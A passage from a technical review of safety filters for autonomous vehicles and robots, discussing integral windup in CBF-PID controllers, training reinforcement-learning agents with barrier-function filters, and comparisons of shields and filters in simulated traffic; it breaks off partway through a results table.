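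Later designs therefore add to the combined program. The engineers who worked with the small car also changed the barrier function to prioritize obstacles directly in the robot's path and to ensure that the function's gradient never vanishes. They tested this on a humanoid robot, which they modelled as able to move in any direction. The robot avoided sticking points even when the obstacle was exactly between it and its goal.

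The modified program in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set and one type on its boundary. Matias and Silvestre (2025) go further in *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees*. Their hybrid controller, which combines continuous control with discrete switching, guarantees both safety and arrival at the goal from any permitted starting point.

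For a car on a road, a route planner or a learning agent that can decide to go around the obstacle is probably the more natural solution. A CLF based on distance to the goal does not account for lanes, and sometimes the car should wait.

### Windup while the filter is in control

A filter can also disturb the PID controller's integral term. While the filter overrides the controller, the error persists and the integral term keeps accumulating it, which control engineers call *windup*. Windup also occurs when a command exceeds what an actuator can deliver. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes it as a routine condition in robotics that leads to overshoot and slow recovery.

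Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a target of 25 m/s, and its integral term is zero. The filter brakes it for an obstacle at an average of 5 m/s², so it stops after 4 seconds. Meanwhile the error rises from 5 to 25 m/s, averaging 15 m/s. The integral of the error reaches 4 × 15 = 60 m, so with K_i = 0.1 the integral term alone is 6 m/s², twice the car's acceleration limit of 3 m/s².

If the obstacle now moves away, the car accelerates at its limit. When it reaches 25 m/s, the error is zero, but the accumulated sum is even larger than when the obstacle moved away. The car keeps speeding up until enough negative error has built up to cancel the sum. With these gains, it reaches 43.7 m/s (157 km/h).

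The standard correction is *back-calculation*. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) explains it as reducing the input to the integral in proportion to the difference between the computed control and the one the actuator delivers. With I for the accumulated sum, the rule becomes

dI/dt = e − K_aw(a_PID − a_applied).

When the car applies exactly what the PID controller commands, the last term is zero and the controller works as usual. When the filter or the acceleration limit reduces the command, the last term lowers the sum. The table shows the effect for K_aw = 2 seconds, with a simple reset for comparison.

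| Correction | Integral term when the obstacle moves away | Highest speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 m/s² | 43.7 m/s |
| Reset to zero when the obstacle moves away | 0 m/s² | 38.0 m/s |
| Back-calculation throughout | −2.8 m/s² | 27.5 m/s |

The reset removes the windup caused by the filter, but the sum grows again while the acceleration limit holds the car back. Back-calculation handles both causes of windup. The remaining overshoot of 2.5 m/s depends on the gains, and tuning them could reduce it further.

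In a CBF-PID controller, a_applied has to be the filtered acceleration. Ordinary anti-windup compares the command only with the actuator limits, so it does not correct for a filter override that stays within them. For example, the filter may hold the car at 22 m/s behind a slower vehicle for several minutes. With ordinary back-calculation, the integral term settles at 3 m/s², and the car reaches 29.1 m/s once the road is clear. If the correction uses the filtered acceleration, the integral term stays near zero and the car peaks at 25.5 m/s.

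A filter that corrects the final command still works when integral windup inflates the PID command, because it limits that command like any other. But windup raises the speed at which the car reaches the next obstacle, which lengthens its stopping distance. If a design only screens manoeuvres and then executes the PID command, the inflated command reaches the throttle uncorrected.

Barrier functions can also help prevent windup. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (2025) uses them to derive an anti-windup correction for linear systems with limited actuator positions. The engineer still has to examine the PID controller and the filter together. Delays or errors in carrying out the filter's correction can affect stability while the filter is active, according to *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026), which gives conditions for choosing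 the nominal controller's gains with this in mind.

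## Training the agent with the constraint in place

A filter that overrides a learning agent can distort what the agent learns, much as overriding a PID controller can inflate its integral term. If the filter prevents every crash during training, the agent never learns which of its proposed actions would have caused one, and it may drive into an obstacle once an engineer removes the filter. An agent that trains without a filter can learn which actions cause crashes, but only by crashing.

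Engineers can add the filter only after training, keep it on during training, or leave it out and build the barrier function into the reward.

| Design | Collisions while learning | Action that the learner records | Learning signal for an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only at deployment | Yes | The proposal, which the car also executes | The crash and its penalty |
| Filter during training | None if the filter is valid | The proposal or the corrected action | Little or none without an extra penalty |
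| Barrier-based reward, no filter | Yes | The proposal, which the car also executes | A penalty before the crash |

Adding the filter after training is the simplest design because training stays the same, but the policy then meets corrections it has never experienced. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a policy together with a learned filter, includes a test in which the policy's actions did not pass through the filter during training. This policy earned less reward because it had not adapted to the corrections.

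### What the learner records

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the obstacle. The agent proposes +3 m/s², and a barrier-function filter with γ = 1 applies −4.6 m/s² instead. The learner can record either +3 or −4.6 as the action that led to the next state.

*On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from actions that the current policy has just chosen. Their update uses the probability with which the policy chose the recorded action, so they have to record the policy's own action, +3. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states this rule and notes that *off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), have a choice. They can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, so they may record the filter's action, −4.6, and treat the filter as an expert to copy.

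Recording +3 is mathematically sound, since the agent is then learning in a modified environment where the throttle sometimes applies the brakes. But the agent learns that full throttle towards a stopped vehicle is harmless, which is true only in that environment. Recording −4.6 avoids this problem but leaves the agent with no data about +3, so it may still overestimate that action's value.

### Many proposals, one safe action

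In the example, the filter turns every proposal between −4.6 and +3 into −4.6, so they all have the same result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and analyses how it affects training.

Many algorithms train two networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the total reward that follows an action. Training shifts the actor's action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the critic has learned the effect of the filter perfectly, its estimate is the same for all proposals from −4.6 to +3. The slope is zero, so training doesn't change an actor that proposes +3. An inaccurate critic's estimate may still have some slope by accident, which can even help.

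A designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy and compute the gradient through the quadratic program. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, but while the filter is active, a small change in the proposed acceleration does not change the applied one, so the gradient is again zero. With several controls, only the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set is zero.

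Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the safety filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. For some on-policy algorithms, even the individual updates are identical. In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable countermeasures this arrangement matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks.

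The usual countermeasure when the filter is part of the environment is an *intervention penalty*. The designer subtracts

w(a_proposed − a_applied)²

from the reward at each step, where w sets the strength. With w = 0.01, proposing +3 costs 0.58 points, proposing −4 costs 0.004, and proposing −4.6 costs nothing. The reward now has a slope that leads the actor towards the safe actions. A constant charge for each intervention would not distinguish +3 from −4, and Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better.

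The penalty also changes the agent's goal. The agent learns to avoid situations in which the filter intervenes, even harmless ones. With γ = 0.5, the filter starts to limit the example car 95 m from the obstacle, so the agent learns to slow down that early too.

### RL-CBF: learning from the corrections

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) presents RL-CBF, an early method for this problem, and describes it as the first to combine barrier-function controllers with *model-free* learning, in which the agent has no model of its own. The paper points out that an ordinary filter leaves the agent exploring around the wrong action. In the example, the agent tries variations of +3, such as +2 or +2.5, and the filter changes them all to −4.6. The agent should instead try variations of −4.6, the action the car actually took.

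Their controller therefore adds up three terms:

u = u_policy + u_earlier + u_now.

The term u_policy is the policy's output, u_earlier is the sum of the corrections from previous rounds of training, and u_now is the correction that the current proposal still needs. In the first round, the policy outputs +3 and the filter adds −7.6. In the next round, the controller adds −7.6 to the policy's output before the filter checks it. An output of +3 then becomes a proposal of −4.6, and an output of +2.5 becomes a proposal of −5.1, which the filter leaves unchanged, so the agent can find out whether braking a little harder is better or worse.

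Computing u_earlier exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving one quadratic program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network to approximate u_earlier. An error in this network invalidates their performance guarantee but does not affect safety, because the last term corrects the action produced by the first two.

The method also learns the part of the dynamics that the designer's model lacks, using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical technique that gives an estimate and its uncertainty. The filter allows for this uncertainty, so the system stays in the safe set with a chosen probability, for example 95%, as long as the quadratic program needs no slack.

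In one test, the agent had to balance a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright, with a model that overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. RL-CBF kept the pendulum within this range throughout training, while the same learning algorithms without a barrier function violated the limit severely. By the last round, the barrier function no longer had to intervene. In another test, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 m from the other cars. RL-CBF always kept this distance, whereas almost all trials without the barrier function had collisions, even late in training. With one of the two learning algorithms, RL-CBF failed to find a good driving policy but still kept the car safe.

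These results assume that the designer already has a valid barrier function. Cheng and colleagues also consider only barriers that are linear in the state, which excludes the stopping-distance function because it has a v² term. The finished controller still contains all three terms, so the filter still runs after training.

### CBF-RL: removing the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, wanted a policy that needs no filter once training is over. They work with humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and whose noisy estimates of their own state make a run-time filter unreliable. Their method, despite its similar name, differs from RL-CBF. It filters actions during training and adds a barrier-based reward for the unfiltered proposal:

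r_cbf = min(ḣ + γh, 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first term is zero if the proposal meets the barrier condition. Otherwise it is minus the size of the violation. For the example car, proposing +3 gives −30 + 4.67 = −25.3. The remaining terms form an intervention penalty that never falls below −1 and is almost flat for large corrections, so most of the gradient for very unsafe proposals comes from the first term. Because each step has only one barrier condition, a short formula replaces the quadratic program, making it practical to train in 4,096 simulated environments at once.

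To separate the effects of the filter and the reward, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of an agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often each one succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with a filter at run time | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
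| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only a filter did worse when run without it than a policy that had never had a filter. Nearly all of the improvement without a run-time filter came from the reward. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It also helped somewhat under random disturbances, where the filter and reward together succeeded in 91.7% of the environments and the reward alone in 87.6%.

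The team then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot without a filter. For obstacle avoidance, h was the distance between the robot and a cylinder around the obstacle. The robot changed its own velocity to avoid obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. For stairs, h was the distance between the moving foot and the front of the next step, to keep the robot from catching its toes. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on sensing its joints. It climbed steps 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without the CBF stumbled, and also climbed outdoor concrete stairs.

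This shows that the method can work on a complicated real machine, but the paper gives no success rate for the humanoid. In simulation, the agent without a run-time filter still failed in about one in fourteen environments.

### Withdrawing the filter gradually

Another approach is to weaken the filter bit by bit during training. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, compared it with two alternatives. A simulated robot moved at 0.2 m/s in an arena 1.5 m square, and the agent controlled only its turning rate. It received +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for colliding with the obstacle. A collision did not end the episode, so a robot that stayed in the obstacle kept losing points. Every method used SAC and ran for 5 million steps with each of 10 random seeds. The barrier function was active only near the obstacle:

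- *CBF Filter* replaces the agent's action with the safe one.
- *CBF Reward* leaves the action unchanged but penalises its difference from the safe one.
- *CBF Decay* applies a weighted average, βa_safe + (1 − β)a_agent, and lowers β steadily until only the agent's action remains.

Plain SAC never learned to reach the goal, apparently because of the accumulated penalties. With CBF Filter, the agent reached the goal reliably after about a million steps, but it drove through the obstacle when the filter was switched off. Its critic assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle, which is the false lesson described above.

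CBF Decay was the only method whose policy earned the maximum reward without the filter. The agent first learned to reach the goal and later, as β fell, to avoid the obstacle. It also learned to leave the obstacle after a collision. In ten runs on a real four-wheeled robot, the paths closely matched those in simulation. However, the agent learns to avoid the obstacle only once the filter has become too weak to prevent collisions, so the method is unsuitable for training on a real vehicle.

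CBF Reward failed, with a reward around zero even when a filter was active in the test. This seems to contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, whose barrier reward worked well without a filter. However, their agent also earned rewards for progress towards the goal, while this one earned nothing until it arrived. The formula may also contain an error, since the printed reward for deviating from the safe action is positive, although the text describes a penalty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against barrier-based rewards in general.

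### A reward that looks ahead to standstill

The barrier function's horizon also matters when the function is used in a reward. Xu and colleagues trained policies for connected vehicles with their backup-horizon CBF, which evaluates an action by the smallest margin that would remain if all vehicles then braked to a stop. Their reward deducts up to one point each for the left road edge, the right road edge and other vehicles, based on how much the proposed action violates the barrier condition. Computing this reward doesn't require a quadratic program.

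For the example car, the margin B is 4.67 m. With λ = 0.2, at least 3.73 m of it must remain after the next step, but accelerating at +3 leaves only 1.64 m. The agent receives a penalty for this 2.1 m violation while the car can still stop. If the reward instead applies the one-step condition to the gap, the car can use up a fifth of its distance from the 2 m clearance in each step. At a gap of 40 m, this is 7.6 m, and the car covers only 2 m in a step, so there is no penalty. The penalty starts only at a gap of about 12 m, when the car needs 33 m to stop.

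The researchers trained ten policies with each of three rewards, half on a roundabout with 16 vehicles and half on an intersection with 12. One reward was a common rule of thumb that penalises a short *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would collide at their present velocities. They then tested every policy on both maps without a filter. A collision between two vehicles counts as two in the collision figures.

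| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Vehicles reaching their goal per second, training map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| One-step CBF | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Backup-horizon CBF | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

The longer horizon reduced collisions by more than 90% on the training map with almost no loss of traffic flow, but the same policies collided about twelve times as often on the unseen map. They had learned from the reward to drive safely only on the training map, and they also collided during training.

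### Fine-tuning without collisions

Xu and colleagues kept the filter on during a second round of training to adapt a policy to a new map without collisions. They started from ten deliberately unsafe policies, taken from an early stage of training with the time-to-collision reward, and fine-tuned each one separately on each of the two maps, for 20 runs in total. They used a multi-agent version of PPO, which is on-policy, so they recorded the action the policy proposed. They also added an intervention penalty proportional to how much the filter changed the vehicle's next speed and steering angle.

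| Method of fine-tuning | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, backup-horizon reward | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| One-step CBF filter with exact distances | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-horizon CBF filter | 0 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the policies had 0.89 collisions per km when run without a filter. Fine-tuning with the backup-horizon filter reduced this rate to 0.04, with most of the reduction in the first 40 of 100 rounds and no collisions during training. The number of vehicles that reached their goals rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies did not avoid collisions by standing still.

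The penalty explains why this agent did not come to depend on the filter as the CBF Filter agent did. Model predictive shielding worked just as well, which suggests that a smooth correction is not essential for learning. A filter that sometimes failed to prevent collisions gave worse results during and after training.

However, 0.04 collisions per km is still one every 25 km, which would be unacceptable on a real road. Each policy also practised on its target map, so the experiment shows how to train safely on a new map but doesn't show that the policy would then be safe on another.

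### Do filters hinder exploration?

A common objection to using filters during training is that they keep the agent from discovering good behaviour. For example, a robot that is never allowed to pass close to an obstacle cannot learn that a narrow gap is a useful shortcut. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a shield that adapts to the situation.

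Dawood and colleagues start with a shield based on model predictive control, which keeps the first planned movement as close as possible to the agent's proposal and requires a minimum distance from every obstacle. When several obstacles are close, the planner may find no solution, so they replace the minimum distance with a cost for being close to an obstacle. A second learning agent, the *supervisor*, sets the weight of this cost for the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, as well as the weights for following the proposal. It receives a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, it receives a penalty for changing the proposal, which is larger when obstacles are far away. The supervisor does not receive the goal's location, so it has no incentive to take risks to get there.

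The agents trained for a million steps in each of three simulated environments, which ranged from one with five pillars to one with eight pillars and eight L-shaped walls, with three random seeds. The agent with the adaptive shield had almost no collisions, while some methods without a shield had up to 200. The agent with the fixed shield had none, but in the two harder environments it reached the fewest goals of all methods. The agent without any safety mechanism reached the most. Collisions increased when the supervisor had information about the goal.

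These results confirm that an overly strict shield can slow learning. But the adaptive shield does better by giving up the hard constraint, much like a barrier filter with slack. It also needs some collisions to learn from, and because these were rare, the researchers copied them several times in its training data. Their main measure, the ratio of goals to collisions, counts zero collisions as one, so it does not distinguish a shield that never failed from one that failed once.

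In other experiments, a filter helped the agent explore. RL-CBF learned faster than the same algorithm without a barrier function, and plain SAC in the small arena learned nothing until a filter kept it out of the obstacle. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes an agent that decides what to do and how long to wait before its next decision. With a shield, the agent could wait longer and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer decisions per episode. A safety-related reward alone did not reproduce this advantage. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that on-policy algorithms benefit more from run time assurance than off-policy ones.

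A filter probably does little harm when it blocks only actions that would lead to a crash, because the agent gains little from repeating them. It does harm when it also blocks safe actions, for example because it represents a car as a disc 5 m wide. If a good model is available, making the filter more accurate is therefore better than making it softer.

### Can the policy do without the filter?

The 2022 comparison concluded that training an agent with such a mechanism always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured this dependence using three simulated robots that had to cross an area with four obstacles. Agents trained with SAC and a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed.

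The same study also tested CBF-RL. With acceleration control and no filter, collisions occurred in 3% to 4% of episodes with one robot, but in 23% to 67% with three robots, depending on the number of obstacles and what the robots could observe. This is probably because the barrier reward discourages robots from approaching anything, which they cannot avoid doing in a crowded crossing. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CBF-RL because this version used SAC, whereas the original used PPO.

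Gadipudi and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is action aliasing, which leads the critic to overvalue unsafe proposals. To avoid this, they record the executed actions and use *implicit Q-learning*, an algorithm that never evaluates the critic on actions missing from the data. The other cause is that a good filter keeps the robots out of dangerous situations, so the data contain almost no examples of how to escape from one. They therefore generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to copy it. This step, which they call *distillation*, requires no driving and so carries no risk of a crash.

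The table shows how often the policies collided without a filter. All of them trained with three robots, and the last column shows a test with 16.

| Training with a filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |

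Distillation made the largest difference. Used alone, it was also the safest option in the larger group, but only 92.6% of robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method. Policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all the settings used in training. In 17 of 18 flights with small real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

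The researchers also prove a limit on how far an imperfect copy can breach the safety constraint. If the policy violates the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, then h never falls below −ν/γ. With γ = 1 per second and violations of at most 0.1 m/s, the robots can intrude into their safety margin by no more than 10 cm. The proof applies to robots that can set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, like those in the table, the corresponding limit can allow intrusion into most of the margin, so the evidence of their safety comes from tests. Zero collisions in 1,800 episodes is still compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 600.

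A policy can learn to act safely without its filter in situations similar to those it trained on, if its training includes a penalty, a barrier reward or distillation. It does not gain the filter's guarantee, and it becomes less safe on new roads or in larger groups. Removing the filter makes sense mainly when the machine cannot run it reliably. For 20 robots, the filter's joint quadratic program took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the available time, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds. The program also needed every robot's state and proposed action.

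There is little reason to take this risk in a car with enough computing power. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary corrections. When Xu and colleagues left the filter on, it changed 6.1% of their fine-tuned policies' actions instead of 13.7%, and vehicles had to fall back on the braking manoeuvre 0.23 times per 1,000 decisions instead of 3.1.

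## Head-to-head tests of collision avoidance

An engineer who keeps a safety filter on in the finished car must choose which one to use. Results from separate papers are of limited help because each paper used its own vehicles, roads and policies. A fair comparison would test several mechanisms with the same policy in the same traffic. Few such tests exist, and none appears to compare all three of the safety shield, the barrier-function filter and the CBF-PID controller.

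Two studies come closest to a head-to-head test of collision avoidance. Xu and colleagues compared model predictive shielding with several barrier-function filters. Zhang and colleagues compared a CBF-PID controller with model predictive control under barrier constraints in their 2023 paper on hierarchical control.

### Unsafe policies in dense traffic

Xu and colleagues used the ten deliberately unsafe policies from their fine-tuning experiment, without further training. The policies drove on the same roundabout and intersection, simulated copies of two real junctions in Aachen, Germany. Each policy ran for one simulated minute from three random starts on each map, for a total of 60 runs per filter. The vehicles had the same limits as the example car, 6 m/s² for braking and 3 m/s² for acceleration, and a speed limit of 50 km/h. The filters had to keep the vehicles at least 10 cm from each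 other and 2 cm from the road edges.

The researchers rebuilt four published types of barrier filter that check only one step ahead. They gave all filters the same solver and tuned each one, first for safety and then for traffic flow. In the table, a *fallback* is a switch to the full braking manoeuvre, and a decision is one time step of one vehicle. A run lost its guarantee if, at any step, the vehicles could no longer have kept the required clearances by all braking.

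| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles reaching their goals per second | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One-step CBF, offset from lane centre | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 | 4.7 ms |
| One-step CBF, discs | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.04 | 7.1 ms |
| One-step CBF, smoothed rectangles | 0.38 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 | 11.3 ms |
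| One-step CBF, exact convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
| Backup CBF | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-horizon CBF | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

The one-step filters reduced collisions by 12% to 82%. Every collision that still occurred under these filters followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. This happened often, since the programs needed slack in 18% to 59% of all steps.

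The three filters that check a braking manoeuvre prevented every collision, on familiar and unfamiliar maps. However, in 14 of the backup CBF's runs, the vehicles reached a state from which braking would not have kept the required clearances. In the worst such state among the filters tested, braking would have fallen 1.21 m short of the required clearance, which means a collision. The policies happened to steer out of these states, so the backup CBF's record was partly due to luck.

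The backup-horizon filter never depended on luck in this way, but its perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the simulator moved the vehicles with the same equations that the filter uses for its predictions. Under those equations, the filter provably prevents collisions, so the test mainly confirms that the program contains no serious errors. The results for the one-step filters are more informative, because they show that filters without this guarantee do let vehicles collide in ordinary dense traffic.

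### The horizon matters more than the shape

The one-step filters look less far ahead than the backup-horizon filter, and most of them use a simplified shape for the vehicles or the road. To find out which of these two main differences causes the collisions, Xu and colleagues changed one part of their own filter at a time.

| Version of the backup-horizon filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Computing time per step |
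|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |
| One-step condition, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Full horizon, capsules | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 9.0 ms |
| Each vehicle covers half of every pair's margin | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 14.2 ms |
| One central program for all vehicles | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |

The vehicles collided 0.61 times per km with exact shapes but only a one-step condition, more often than with three of the four published filters. With capsules and the full horizon, they did not collide, so the short horizon caused the collisions. Coarse shapes may help a one-step filter slightly, because a larger shape makes it brake earlier.

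The capsules doubled the number of fallbacks but did not reduce the number of vehicles that reached their goals, and they cut computing time by more than a quarter. An engineer could do without exact geometry on these maps, although it is one of the method's claimed advantages.

A one-step filter succeeded in the road-boundary test by Xu, Che and Alrifaee, which is consistent with this because their model car had far stronger brakes for its size and no other traffic to avoid.

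The last row of the table shows the results when one computer solved the problem for all the vehicles. They were no safer, and the central program became too slow for the time step of 0.1 seconds once there were 20 vehicles. When each vehicle solved its own program, the average computing time rose only from 3.3 ms with two vehicles to 8.0 ms with 50. In dense traffic the vehicles drive more slowly, so each one has to consider only the few neighbours it could reach before stopping. Both averages assume that every vehicle has its own computer.

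### Many small corrections or a few large ones

On average, a vehicle under model predictive shielding fell back to emergency braking once every 1.5 seconds of driving, compared with once every 30 seconds under the backup-horizon barrier filter.

The comparison favours the barrier filter, however, because it counts the filter's fallbacks but not its smaller corrections. The shield makes no smaller corrections, so its 65.7 fallbacks per 1,000 decisions are all of its interventions, or 6.6% of decisions. When Xu and colleagues later ran the same unsafe policies with the backup-horizon filter, it changed 13.7% of the policies' actions. The barrier filter therefore seems to intervene about twice as often as the shield, but usually more gently.

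Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted every change to the nominal action. They compared a backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, all of which rely on a backup policy. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the vehicle could safely switch to the backup after the next step, while gatekeeper searches for the latest moment within a set horizon at which the vehicle could do so.

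For example, suppose a car 4.6 m long is driving at 10 m/s toward a 4 m wide lane that crosses its path 9 m ahead. Another vehicle will arrive in that lane in 3 seconds. The car needs 8.3 m to stop, so it can stop before the lane if it brakes now. If it waited one more step of 0.1 seconds, it would stop with its nose in the lane, so model predictive shielding makes it brake. But if the car keeps its speed for a full second and then brakes, it stops after 18.3 m, beyond the 17.6 m it needs to clear the lane. It stops after 2.7 seconds, before the other vehicle arrives. Gatekeeper finds this option and lets the car continue.

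In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to move into a pocket in the wall. In the other, a car with a detailed tyre model drove along a five-lane motorway, and the backup policy was to change to an empty lane.

| Filter | Nominal action unchanged, corridor | Goal reached, corridor | Nominal action unchanged, motorway | Computing time, corridor |
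|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 ms |

On the motorway, the car's own lane was clear, so no intervention was needed. The backup CBF and the shield still started lane changes because they assessed safety using the backup manoeuvre. In the corridor, both kept sending the robot back to its pocket, while Gatekeeper made the robot wait once for the obstacle to pass and then let it go. Gatekeeper was as fast as the shield when it checked all switching times in parallel.

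These are averages over only five trials in situations that suit gatekeeper well. The search also requires predicting what the nominal policy will do for up to ten seconds. This is easy for the conventional controllers in these tests but harder for a neural network that reacts to every movement of the surrounding traffic. If the horizon is too short, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding, which Kim and colleagues prove is a special case of gatekeeper.

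A benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compares the types of intervention more directly. It gives masking, replacement and projection the same set of safe states, so they differ only in how they handle unsafe actions. The agents had to balance a pendulum or hold a drone in place in a two-dimensional simulation, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The safety constraint was to stay within a permitted range of states, and there were no obstacles to avoid.

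All three methods kept the agents safe throughout, while unfiltered agents still violated the constraint after training converged. In the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest interventions. One likely reason is that projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range, so the system stays close to the limit and soon needs another correction. A random safe action usually moves the system further from the limit.

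Small numerical errors also sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Their own new method was a form of masking, so they had no obvious stake in this ranking. But replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one is more acceptable for a hovering drone than for a car with passengers, where it could suddenly jerk the steering wheel.

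### Switching and optimising on a spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) also compares shields and barrier filters, but outside road traffic. In its simulations, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another from almost 10 km away. To prevent a crash, its permitted speed falls as it gets closer, down to 0.2 m/s at contact. The nominal controller was a conventional one that ignored the speed limits.

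The researchers tested two filters that switch to a backup control and two that optimise the control under barrier conditions. One filter of each kind used a formula for the safe set, and the other simulated a backup manoeuvre. The four filters include close relatives of model predictive shielding (switching with a simulated backup), the ordinary CBF-QP (optimising with a formula) and the backup CBF (optimising with a simulated backup). The table shows their computing times as multiples of the fastest.

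| Filter | Formula for the safe set | Simulated backup |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Optimising | 3.3 | 13.3 |

All four kept the spacecraft within its limits. The switching filter with a simulated backup *chattered*, meaning it jumped back and forth between the nominal controller and the backup. The optimising filters began to slow the spacecraft before it reached the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to safety filters, shows the same contrast on a model much like the example car, with one position, one speed and a bounded acceleration. In that model, the switching filter goes straight from full acceleration to full deceleration, while the optimising filter intervenes gradually.

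Simulating the backup probably takes most of the computing time, since a filter that already does so needs only 18% more time to optimise as well. Xu and colleagues found an even smaller difference, 12.6 ms against 12.3 ms, and the quadratic programs took at most 0.2 ms. The backup CBF in the corridor test was much slower than the shield, probably because it also calculates how each point of the simulated path responds to the current control.

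Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a switching filter where computing power is scarce and an optimising filter for real operations. In a car with a modern computer, a switching filter saves too little computation to justify its abrupt braking.

### CBF-PID against model predictive control

None of these tests includes a CBF-PID controller. The main test that does, Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of *Safe-RMM*, uses one based on the 2022 shield. In Safe-RMM, a learned policy chooses a manoeuvre, and a model predictive controller carries it out under barrier conditions that allow for errors in the observed positions and speeds of other vehicles.

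The researchers used the CARLA driving simulator, which also controlled the "human-driven" vehicles. At an intersection, two human-driven vehicles ran a red light while three connected vehicles were crossing. On a motorway, three connected vehicles followed three human-driven ones, one of which braked suddenly. In each scenario, each system drove 50 episodes with perfect observations and 50 with each of three kinds of observation error. This made 400 episodes per system, except for the rule-based planner, which drove only at the intersection.

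The table adds up the collisions over the four conditions and averages the efficiency score, which rewards speed and progress towards the destination.

| System | Collisions, intersection (200 episodes) | Collisions, motorway (200 episodes) | Efficiency, intersection | Efficiency, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with PID, no shield | 140 | 145 | 146 | 74 |
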